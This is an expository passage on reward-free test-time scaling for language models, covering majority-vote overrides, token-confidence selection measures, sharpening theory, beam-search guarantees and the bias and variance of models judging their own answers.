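If a correct answer is among the samples but loses the vote, another method might recover it, but that method must also leave correct votes alone. Its effect on accuracy is the number of wrong votes it corrects minus the number of correct votes it overturns, all divided by the number of questions.

When a majority vote is wrong, the samples often contain no right answer to recover. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave 150 competition mathematics questions to three open reasoning models, with 16 samples per vote. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was among the samples in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect judge of those samples would have failed in the other 57%.

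Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers and overturned the vote if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When the same model simply answered the question again, a threshold of five out of eight raised accuracy by 0.7 points, and a threshold of seven never changed a vote. The voting condition predicts this, because drawing more samples from the same distribution only adds more votes.

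Changing the prompt can change that distribution. Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, compare the leading answer with the runner-up in three sets of samples. The original vote gives them b₁ and b₂ votes. In another set, the model has to state its interpretation of the problem before solving it, which gives f₁ and f₂. In the last, it gets an interpretation taken from one of the competing answers and solves the problem again, which gives g₁ and g₂. ARBITER chooses the runner-up if

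log[(b₂ + 1)/(b₁ + 1)] + r_f log[(f₂ + 1)/(f₁ + 1)] + r_g log[(g₂ + 1)/(g₁ + 1)] > 0.

The weights r_f and r_g are the shares of new attempts that end on one of the two answers. In one of Cai and colleagues' cases, the original vote favoured the leader 18 to 4, but the new sets favoured the runner-up 13 to 8 and 4 to 0. If both weights are 1, the sum is about −1.3 + 0.4 + 1.6 = 0.7, and the runner-up wins. The four attempts in the last set outweigh the 22 original votes because the formula depends mainly on ratios. They chose this because many answers from one model may repeat the same error and should not count as independent evidence.

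The method improved on voting across three model families and three mathematics benchmarks. With Llama-3.1-8B on high-school mathematics, it gained about four points, or 22% of the gain that perfect selection from the pool would have given. A model's outputs can therefore sometimes provide evidence against its own majority answer. But most of the more direct corrections that Cai and colleagues tried, including broad self-review, did more harm than good.

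*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar harm from an outside judge. Three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions and split two to one on 39% of them. The minority was right in about a quarter of the splits. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose a side, it corrected 70 wrong majority votes but overturned 94 correct ones.

A small classifier did better by using features such as how often the models endorsed each other's arguments or changed sides. It corrected 39 wrong votes and overturned 9 correct ones, a gain of 1.7 points. However, the method is not reward-free, because He and colleagues trained the classifier on questions with known answers and used those answers again to set a threshold for each benchmark. They also chose the thresholds on the same predictions they used to report the gain, so the reported gain is probably somewhat larger than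 it would be on new questions.

Running code gives a model information it did not already have. When Ma and Zhang asked the models to write programs that compute the answer, and required six of eight outputs to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 votes per 100 and made no correct vote wrong. This does not check the answer itself, because a program can run without error and still solve the wrong problem. But execution seems to matter, because in a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict the outputs of the same programs changed no votes. However, the gain came from only five distinct questions.

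Answers from a stronger model can help most in close votes. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, replaced one of seven votes from GPT-4o-mini on mathematics problems. One replacement can change the result only if the leader is at most two votes ahead, which was true in 158 of 570 cases. In those cases, an answer from the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised accuracy by 15 points, while another answer from GPT-4o-mini raised it by 4.5. With the roles reversed, the weaker model's answer had no clear effect. Shu found serious harm only in an artificial version where each vote recorded whether an answer was right or wrong.

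Once a stronger model has answered, though, the weaker model's vote may be unnecessary. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, help from Qwen3-30B raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.6%. A vote among Qwen's eight answers, without the DeepSeek model's 16, scored 84.0%.

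## Confidence and the sharpening explanation of self-improvement

Majority voting counts every sample equally, even if the model was almost as likely to write something else. But a language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and these probabilities give every candidate a confidence score. The scores require almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities. Unlike majority voting, they also work for programs and other outputs without a short final answer.

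### Three measures of confidence

Let y₁ to y_n be the n tokens of a response y to a prompt x, and let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes that response. Its sequence log-probability is

log π(y | x) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁).

This rewards responses that the model is likely to write and also short ones, because each further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of about 1.2%. A 100-token answer with 0.95 per token has about 0.6%, so it scores lower even though each of its tokens is more probable. Dividing the sum by n removes this penalty. The resulting average log-probability ranks responses in the same order as perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text.

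Average token entropy uses the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the one it drew. If p_ij is the probability of token j at position i, then

H = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ p_ij log p_ij.

Entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability, so low entropy counts as high confidence.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a third measure. Self-certainty is the distance between the model's distribution and a uniform one over the V tokens in its vocabulary:

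SC = −(1/(nV)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · p_ij).

Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of unlikely tokens are. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, entropy is 0.43 and self-certainty is 1.19. If the probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001, two tokens are almost equally likely. Entropy rises to 0.71, which indicates lower confidence, but self-certainty also rises, to 2.42, which indicates higher confidence.

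The measures also need different levels of access to the model's probabilities. Sequence log-probability needs one number per generated token, whereas exact entropy and self-certainty need the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, note that commercial services typically expose probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. These are usually enough to approximate entropy, because unlikely tokens add little to it, but not to approximate self-certainty. Voting and pairwise self-judgement need only the text.

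A confidence score can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing between candidates. If a model is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 80%, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all the candidates tie. Such a score lacks within-question discrimination, the ability to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. The term comes from *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, a survey of uncertainty methods by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026).

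### The most probable response and the most probable answer

Choosing the most probable response can give a different result from voting, even with unlimited samples. Suppose one worked solution that ends in 24 has a probability of 10%, and thirty differently worded solutions that end in 18 have a probability of 2% each. The most probable response ends in 24, but voting would choose 18 because the solutions that end in 18 have a combined probability of 60%.

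Voting adds up the probability of every response that reaches the same answer, while sequence log-probability scores each wording separately. Scoring by log-probability therefore disadvantages an answer that the model can explain in many ways. Real solutions run to hundreds of tokens, so small differences in phrasing can easily affect the score more than a difference in the answer.

### The objection that a model cannot create information

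Since the candidates and the signal come from the same model, it is not obvious how search could improve anything. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that sampling and ranking a model's own outputs cannot add information missing from its weights.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this but reply that a model can contain knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known efficient method always works.

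Greedy decoding, which writes the most probable token at each step, can miss the most probable response. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 0.2. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that full response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A and therefore misses the most probable response, which starts with B. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable response only if that response has a probability above one half.

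So search can raise accuracy without adding information. In the earlier example of a vote against ten wrong answers, a single sample was usually wrong, even though the right answer was already the model's most likely answer.

The reply rests on the empirical premise that the responses a model scores highly tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues motivate this premise with the generation-verification gap, the improvement available because a model can judge outputs better than it can produce them. They then assume the premise holds and analyse how much computation is needed to reach those responses.

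### How sharpening works

Sharpening moves a model's probability towards the outputs it already rates highly. If r(y) is the score that the model gives its own response, the sharpened distribution is

π*(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

This distribution gives the best trade-off between a high average score and staying close to the original model. β sets the penalty for moving away from that model, so a smaller β gives a sharper distribution.

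If the score is the log-probability itself, the formula raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, it squares them. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three responses become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, or about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 after rescaling. With β = 0.1, the first response's probability rises to about 0.996.

Sharpening on log-probability never changes the order of the responses. If the correct response started at 0.3, its probability falls to 0.24 and approaches zero as β shrinks.

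A search can approximate sharpening with best-of-N selection, but it can find the most probable response only if that response is among the N samples. If the response has a probability of 50%, five samples include it 97% of the time. If it has a probability of 1%, a 95% chance of including it takes about 300 samples. Huang and colleagues summarise the number of samples needed in a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the model's probability of producing its most probable response, y*. This differs from coverage in the sense of pass@N, the chance that at least one of N samples is correct, because y* may be wrong.

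They also prove that, for methods that can only draw responses and read their probabilities, the number of samples needed to sharpen a model grows in proportion to this coefficient in the worst case. Much of their theory concerns training a model to write the high-scoring responses directly, which avoids repeating the search for every question. However, confidence can become useless as a signal when it is used as the training reward.

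### Best-of-50 tests

Huang and colleagues tested the premise on seven models and six tasks. Four of the models were from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, and the others were Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. All are weak by current standards. The tasks were two sets of mathematics problems, a set of true-or-false logic questions, and multiple-choice questions in college biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they drew 50 responses and chose the one with the highest log-probability.

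The selected response beat a random sample in all 42 combinations of model and task. Random sampling is a weak baseline here because Huang and colleagues sampled without reducing randomness, which lets through many unlikely tokens. The results against greedy decoding were mixed. Every model improved on at least one task, and every task improved for at least one model. That would be possible with gains in only seven of the 42 combinations, though Huang and colleagues report that gains were common.

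Accuracy usually stopped rising after 10 or 20 samples. Fifty samples are unlikely to include the most probable response when responses are hundreds of tokens long. So the tests mainly support the claim that the more probable responses in a small pool tend to be better, which is weaker than the theory's premise.

In some cases, more samples made the results worse. Llama-3.2-3B was already weak on some tasks, and its probabilities were a poor guide to which responses were right. With GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics, selection favoured short responses that left out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length generally gave larger gains than using the plain log-probability, and so did majority voting.

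Almost every question had a correct answer among the 50 samples, which suggests that a better signal could achieve much more. However, on the true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, 50 random guesses would include a correct answer about as often.

### Selection by self-certainty

Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with perplexity and voting, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a set of competition mathematics problems with 64 samples each, a random sample was right 49.1% of the time. Choosing by perplexity raised this to 52.0% and choosing by self-certainty to 56.7%, but majority voting reached 63.4%. Perplexity was a weak criterion partly because it favoured repetitive responses that never reached an answer, since repeated text is easy to predict.

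They then combined confidence with voting by ranking the N samples by self-certainty and giving the sample in place k a vote worth (N − k + 1)^p. With p = 0, this is ordinary voting. When p is large enough, the most confident sample decides the result alone.

One of their examples has six answers to a shopping problem. From most to least confident, they are 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50, and the right answer is 64. Choosing the most confident answer returns 12.5, and majority voting returns 50. With p = 1, the votes are worth 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, so 64 wins with 9 points, while 12.5 and 50 get 6 each.

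On the competition problems, the best setting of p reached 64.1%, 0.7 points above ordinary voting, while p = 2 gave 60.0%. Kang and colleagues recommend tuning p on a small set of questions with known answers. A search tuned this way uses some outside information, and its gain over voting is small enough to depend on the tuning.

Accuracy also depends on how the vote uses confidence. Returning the answer with the highest average self-certainty among its samples reduced accuracy to 32.9%, far below a random pick. Under this rule, an answer that appears only once can win if its sample has very high self-certainty, and larger pools contain more such answers.

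Confidence is more useful on programming problems, where ordinary voting doesn't apply. Using self-certainty to choose among 64 samples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 21.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 19.1% using greedy decoding. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 55.4%, compared with 52.1%.

### When wrong answers are more confident

Self-certainty was much less reliable in later tests. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods with five models on six benchmarks of mathematics, logic, programming and tool use. Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty did worse than picking one at random in 15 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, including four of the five on tool use.

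Kong and colleagues traced the problem to difficulty. Over all LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-OSS-120B was more confident in its correct programs than in its incorrect ones. On problems that it solved less than 20% of the time, the order reversed, and average confidence was 9.03 for incorrect programs and 8.79 for correct ones. Extremely high scores were also more common among the incorrect programs. A search that returns the most confident candidate is therefore likely to pick one of these high-scoring incorrect programs, and the risk grows with the number of candidates. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the results of choosing by average confidence improved at first as more samples were drawn, then became much worse. This is an example of overoptimisation, which the fourth premise of the argument for reward-free search rules out.

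Both groups responded by looking at when the model is uncertain. Kong and colleagues score a response by

S = C_final − α · C_initial,

where C_initial and C_final are the average confidence near the start and at the end of the reasoning. They use α = 3, so early confidence counts heavily against a response. If one response goes from 8 to 10 and another from 9 to 11, their scores are −14 and −16. The first wins, although the second was more confident at both ends.

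Zhao and colleagues mark the high-entropy (uncertain) stretches of each response and compute their average position, weighted by length. If a 1,000-token response has an uncertain stretch of 30 tokens around position 100 and another of 10 tokens around position 700, the average is (30 × 100 + 10 × 700) / 40 = 250, or 0.25 of the way through. If the two lengths are swapped, the average is 0.55 of the way through. The search removes outliers such as garbled text, then returns the response with the lowest average.

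This rule beat a random pick in all 30 combinations, but some of the most striking gains come from very small tests. The rise from 76.5% to 90.0% for GPT-OSS-120B on a 2025 mathematics competition amounts to about four questions out of 30.

Kong and colleagues' score raised the same model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 65.7% to 69.7%. When they split the problems into three equal groups by difficulty, the score made almost no difference on the easy group. Compared with choosing by average confidence, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6% on the medium group and from 13.4% to 17.2% on the hard group.

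The signal is still weak on hard problems, where users need it most. On problems solved less than 20% of the time, a correct response outscored an incorrect one in about 61% of pairs, compared with roughly half when responses were scored by average confidence. The result also depends on how the score is set up. Including the final answer along with the reasoning lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench to 62.2%, worse than picking a response at random. On competition mathematics with a Qwen model, three of the four versions of the score also did worse than a random pick, but the differences were within the margin of error.

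Both papers explain the pattern as exploration followed by convergence. A model that considers several approaches spreads its probability among them, which lowers its early confidence. The evidence is a correlation between when the model is confident and whether its answer is correct, so other explanations are possible. For example, early confidence might mean that the model has mistaken a hard problem for a familiar one.

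In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use confidence to filter out weak reasoning during or after generation. A filter only has to remove poor candidates, so a few overconfident ones do less damage than they would if the most confident candidate were always selected.

### Confidence during the search

Confidence can also guide a search before any response is complete. Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, in *Guided by Gut*, build solutions one reasoning step at a time. The confidence of a step s with m tokens is

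C(s) = exp((1/m) Σ log p(token)),

which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The search adds half of a novelty score, the share of tokens in the step that are new to the solution. With a budget of 32 paths, it grows 16 separate solutions, writes two possible next steps for each, and keeps the one with the higher total. A vote weighted by confidence then chooses the final answer.

On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this search raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 26.8% for a single attempt to 58.9%. Majority voting over 32 samples reached 52.2%. But Ghasemabadi and colleagues had first trained the model on 817 problems with known answers, rewarding confidence in correct solutions and penalising it in wrong ones. Without that training, the search scored 54.5%, so search using the model's original confidence accounted for only about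 a third of the lead over voting. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the trained version did no better than voting at 32 samples.

On LiveCodeBench, the untrained small model scored 16.5% with the search and 16.9% without it. After training only on mathematics, it scored 20.1% with the search. Better confidence may carry over to programming, but the trained model may also write better programs. The comparison does not include the trained model's score without the search.

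### A guarantee for beam search

Beam search extends each of a fixed number b of partial responses by one token in several ways, then keeps the b most probable results. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a version with no reward model returns the correct response with high probability.

Their algorithm doesn't need to read the model's probabilities. It draws the next token N times after each partial response and uses the observed frequencies as estimates. It drops tokens whose frequency is below a threshold, since rare tokens are easy to overestimate, and finally returns the complete response with the highest estimated probability. To keep the expected loss below δ, it is enough for N to be a constant multiple of

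(C/κ²) · log(eLC/δ).

L is the length of the response, and C is 1 divided by the lowest probability the model gives to any token of the correct response. κ is the margin by which the correct response must lead competing responses.

The advantage over drawing whole responses comes from C. If a correct response has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the model writes it about once in 70,000 attempts, but C is only 1.25.

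The condition on κ is very strict. For every length t, the first t tokens of the correct response must be at least e^(κt) times as probable as any other sequence of t tokens, including one that differs only in the last token. In that case the probabilities of the earlier tokens cancel, so the correct token at position t must be at least e^(κt) times as probable as any alternative. The correct token is therefore always the most probable next token, and greedy decoding would produce the correct response without any search. The theorem adds a way to produce it when a service lets users sample tokens but not see their probabilities.

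The condition also means that long responses require more computation than the formula suggests. If every position in the 50-token example has a single alternative with a probability of 0.2, the correct token is four times as probable, and κ can be at most (log 4)/50, or about 0.028. The theorem then requires at least 156,000 draws after each partial response. The constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, and a real search might need far fewer draws, but at this length the theorem guarantees no saving over sampling whole responses.

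He and colleagues show that some condition of this kind is necessary. They construct a case without it in which a beam of width one discards the correct response at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The earlier example with tokens A and B shows how this can happen. The most probable full response starts with B, but a beam of width one keeps only A after the first step, while a beam of width two would keep both.

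A user also can't calculate the theorem's threshold, because it depends on the unknown probability of the correct token. A usable version instead sets the threshold at 30% of the most frequent token's frequency. In their main experiments, He and colleagues used a simulated language model and chose among the surviving responses with a noisy reward model, so those results don't test the reward-free version.

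The theorem assumes that the correct response is the most probable one, and the proof uses only the probabilities. If a wrong response is the most probable at every length by the same margin, the search will return it just as reliably, and a larger budget will make that more certain.

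## Judging compared with answering: random and systematic errors

Repeated self-judgement can entrench a wrong answer, as a larger budget for beam search can. It removes random errors, which vary from one verdict to the next, but makes the judge's systematic errors more certain. The benefit of extra judging therefore depends on how well the model judges its own answers and how many of its misjudgements recur.

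### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the accuracy that a model gains when it filters its answers by its own verdicts:

gap = J(f[w]) − J(f).

J(f) is the average accuracy of model f. The weight w is 1 for answers that the judge passes and 0 for the rest, and f[w] is the distribution of the answers that pass. If u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gap on a single question works out as

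Cov(w, u) / E[w].

The gap is positive whenever the judge passes a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, and as a judge it passes 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Right answers then make up 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.24), or 57%, of those that pass, so the gap is 57 − 40 = 17 points. The relative gap divides this gain by the 60 points of possible improvement, which gives 29%.

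Song and colleagues measured the absolute and relative gaps in base models, which have had no instruction training, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On grade-school and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing with nearly every judging method. When models reasoned before grading an answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used in their initial training on text. The absolute gap showed no such trend. In one comparison of Qwen-2 models, it was 2.8 points for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the one with 72 billion.

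A rising relative gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models judge better. If the judge in the example kept the same pass rates but the model were right 80% of the time, filtering would raise accuracy to 89%. The gap would fall to 9 points while the relative gap rose to 44%.

Tests in which one model judged another's answers give better evidence. Larger judges produced larger gaps when the generator was held fixed, so judging does seem to improve with scale. When the generator grew and the judge stayed the same, the gap shrank, partly because a better generator leaves fewer errors to remove and partly, Song and colleagues suggest, because its errors are harder to detect.

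### Where judging should be easier

Some answers take much less work to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes many trial divisions, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Likewise, anyone can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it. The advantage is smaller for a long sum, where the obvious check is to add the numbers again. A recalled fact may have no working to check, so a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will probably also judge that answer correct.

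Judging should be easier than answering in Sudoku, because solving a large puzzle can take an enormous search while checking a finished grid is quick. On 288 small four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to about 26%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing, possibly because they couldn't carry out the check. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen far more checking of mathematics than of Sudoku in their training.

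On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, no model gained as much as one point from filtering. The 72-billion-parameter model answered 41% correctly and gained 0.3 points.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a fictional cure for a fictional disease. The models often learned to judge statements about these facts before they could recall the answers, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than judgement. But when further training replaced an answer with a new one, the models recalled the new answer and accepted both the old and new answers as true.

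Another test measured how well commercial models recall and judge stock-market closing values, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. GPT 5.4 produced the right figures 45% of the time and judged 73% of true and false statements correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and 83%. With more reasoning, GPT 5.4's recall stayed at 45% and its accuracy in judging statements rose only to 75%, because it accepted more true statements but also slightly more false ones.

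These pairs of percentages overstate the advantage of judging, because random guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right on average. The smallest GPT 5.4 model recalled nothing and judged 39% of statements correctly, a gap of 39 points even though its judgement was worse than chance.

The false statements also differ from the errors that a search has to catch, because Davidson and colleagues made them by altering the true figures at random. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the score half the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. If it were given one true and one false score, and its two verdicts were independent, it would accept only the true one in 70% of cases (0.8 × 0.88). In reward-free search, however, the model has to propose the true score itself, and the false scores are its own errors, which it may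 well accept. The study didn't test selection among a model's own answers.

This difference may explain why Song and colleagues found no gap for facts. Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that training data covers the facts in Natural Questions so well that models can recall them as well as they can judge answers. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a model that got 59% of the questions wrong.

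### Why repetition corrects only some errors

The generation-verification gap depends on how often a judge is right, but the benefit of repetition depends on whether it errs on the same pairs each time. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, separate these errors by looking at pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Let Z be 1 if the wrong answer ranks at least as high as the right one, and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that Z is 1. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and therefore

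p = E[Z²] = (E[Z])² + Var(Z) = p² + p(1 − p).

Averaged over all such pairs, the p² term measures ranking bias and the p(1 − p) term measures ranking variance. A judge that tosses a coin has p = 0.5, so its error is half bias and half variance. A judge that always prefers the wrong answer has p = 1, so its error is all bias.

Here p describes the whole ranking procedure, so it changes with the number of verdicts. If the verdicts on a pair are independent and each is wrong less than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as votes accumulate, so p falls towards 0 and both the variance and the bias vanish. If each verdict is wrong more than half the time, p rises towards 1, so the variance still vanishes but the bias grows.

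The table compares two judges whose single verdicts are right 70% of the time. One is equally reliable on every pair. The other is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and 30% of the time on the rest.

| Judge | Verdicts per pair | Accuracy | Bias (p²) | Variance (p(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every pair | 1 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 70% on every pair | 25 | 98.3% | 0.0003 | 0.017 |
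| 80% on most pairs, 30% on the rest | 1 | 70% | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 80% on most pairs, 30% on the rest | 25 | 80.3% | 0.193 | 0.004 |

With more votes, the uniform judge's accuracy approaches 100% and the uneven judge's approaches 80%. The uneven judge's consistency doesn't show which pairs it gets wrong, because its majority verdicts become just as stable on those pairs as on the others.

The table also shows that a judge's bias term depends on the number of verdicts. The uniform judge has a bias of 0.09 after one verdict, which disappears with repetition. Only the bias that remains after many repetitions is systematic. This is why Buvanesh and colleagues found that measured bias usually fell at first and then levelled off.

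### Choosing which candidates to compare

Changing the input to each judge call could reduce systematic errors as well as random ones. The V1 method of Singh and colleagues schedules comparisons like a Swiss-system chess tournament. Once every candidate has had a minimum number of comparisons, the method sorts the candidates by current score and pairs neighbours, because comparing closely ranked candidates should give more information than comparing candidates ranked far apart.

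Each comparison counts in proportion to the difference between its two ratings, which run from 1 to 10, and every comparison has a small minimum weight. A candidate that wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7 gets weights of 6/9 and 1/9. Its score is 6/7, or 0.86, while its plain win rate would be 0.5.

Singh and colleagues also tried the method on 300 real software issues. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue and chose one without running any of them or seeing the rest of the code. Patches chosen by pairwise comparison fixed 33.3% of the issues, compared with 28.3% when each patch was graded separately and 26.3% when the first patch was always used.

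SCORPIO, the method that Buvanesh and colleagues propose, drops the tournament. It shuffles the candidates, divides them into groups of four, and has the model rate all four in a single call. It then reshuffles and repeats, and finally returns the candidate with the highest average rating. With 128 candidates, a round takes 32 calls, while pointwise scoring, which grades each candidate alone, takes 128. (The same ratings can guide tree search and recombination.)

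A comparison of SCORPIO with V1 and pointwise scoring used 128 candidates per problem and two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. On competition mathematics and logic puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the better of the other two methods, and it matched that method's best result with 17% to 41% less compute. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached similar accuracy.

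One mathematics problem shows how grading solutions in groups can expose an error that grading them separately misses. The task is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 answers, 45 gave the right value, 1/576, and 67 gave 576, so majority voting selected the wrong answer. The mistaken solutions assumed that each number was greater than 1. When the model graded one of these solutions alone, it gave the maximum rating in 19 of 20 trials. When it graded the same solution in random groups of four, it gave that solution a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 ratings. About 73% of such groups would contain at least one right answer, and in a group that did, the model identified the disagreement, tested the assumption and rejected it.

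This single case was chosen as an illustration, but joint scoring also had lower bias than pointwise scoring across the tests. On programming problems, however, groups of eight had higher bias than smaller groups, possibly because eight programs are harder to compare at once.

The two studies differ on whether Swiss-tournament pairing is better than random pairing. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% of 131 programming problems with Swiss pairing and 72.5% with random pairing, a difference of five problems. Buvanesh and colleagues found that random pairing gave similar or lower ranking error at high budgets. Swiss pairing had more variance, probably because close comparisons are harder to make consistently, but it had less bias on programming problems. The result from Buvanesh and colleagues is probably more reliable for large pools, because they tested larger pools and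 averaged over 20 runs. Singh and colleagues had only 16 candidates per problem and may have found an advantage that applies to smaller pools.

### The shortfall that more judging leaves

SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage across the two models and three benchmarks. Sampling more candidates tends to widen such gaps. When V1 chose among GPT-OSS-20B's programs, the gap grew from about 5 points with 8 candidates to 11 points with 128.

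Buvanesh and colleagues report that bias made up 66% to 87% of SCORPIO's ranking error after 20 rounds of scoring. They estimate that this share would rise to between 91% and 99% with unlimited rounds, assuming that the variance keeps falling along the same curve and the bias stays at its 20-round level.

That estimate is less striking than it sounds because, with enough repetition, nearly all of any judge's remaining error is bias, even if very little error remains. Each candidate's average rating settles, which fixes the order of every pair unless the two averages are equal. A more informative result is that going from 10 rounds to 20 changed the bias by at most 8%, while the variance fell by 19% to 28%. The percentages describe errors over all pairs, but selection accuracy depends only on which candidate comes first, so they don't directly show how much of the 14.3 points is due to bias.

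The shortfall also occurs with larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for software agents, and used SCORPIO to choose among them. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage, and again the variance kept falling while some bias remained. The judge saw summaries of the attempts, which may have left out evidence it needed.

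Better selection could also improve the results of newer models. On the Terminal-Bench 4 leaderboard, always choosing the best of five attempts would raise accuracy over a single attempt by 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Fable 5.1.

### Using another model as the judge

If a model repeats its own errors when it judges, a judge with different errors might help. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues had other models judge Qwen3.5-4B's candidates. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ranking error fell from 0.17 to 0.07 on mathematics and from 0.23 to 0.13 on programming. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programming. A search that uses another model as the judge is only loosely reward-free, as is a vote among different models.

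The result doesn't show whether the judge helps because it differs from the generator or because it is better. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the generator's own family, also reduced bias and raised accuracy as the judge. A user who has a stronger model could also use it to write the answers. In the pairing experiment by Singh and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% of LiveCodeBench problems from the same period by choosing among just 16 of its own programs, more than when it judged Qwen's programs.

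Comparing Qwen3.5-4B with Gemma-4-E4B better isolates the effect of changing the judge, because the two had almost the same bias on programming problems. They disagreed on 13.9% of pairs. Gemma was right and Qwen wrong on 7.7% of all pairs, and the reverse was true on 6.2%. Replacing one judge with the other would therefore mostly exchange one set of errors for another, but combining them might correct some of each judge's errors.

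Combining models could correct more errors if the models shared fewer of them. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the false basketball score in 17% of cases, 2.3 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. An outside judge would also avoid self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, but this bias probably matters less when one model wrote all the candidates.

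### How much finer judging adds

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, are more optimistic about using compute for judging. Their method averages all the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, whereas an ordinary judge writes a single rating. Suppose a judge gives one candidate a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives another 70% and 30%. The most likely rating is 5 for both, but the averages are 4.9 and 4.7.

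In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated two attempts at a database task 100 times. Written ratings from 1 to 5 tied 88 times and were higher for the correct attempt the other 12 times. Weighted averages on a 20-point scale never tied, and were higher for the correct attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. The finer scale makes a single call much more useful, but it may add less over many calls, because averaging the written ratings would also have identified the correct attempt.

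Averaging 16 ratings instead of using one raised the judge's accuracy only modestly, from 74.7% to 77.5%, on pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. If 16 verdicts were independent and each had a 74.7% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. Most of the judge's errors must therefore recur from one rating to the next. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns to correlated biases on harder examples.

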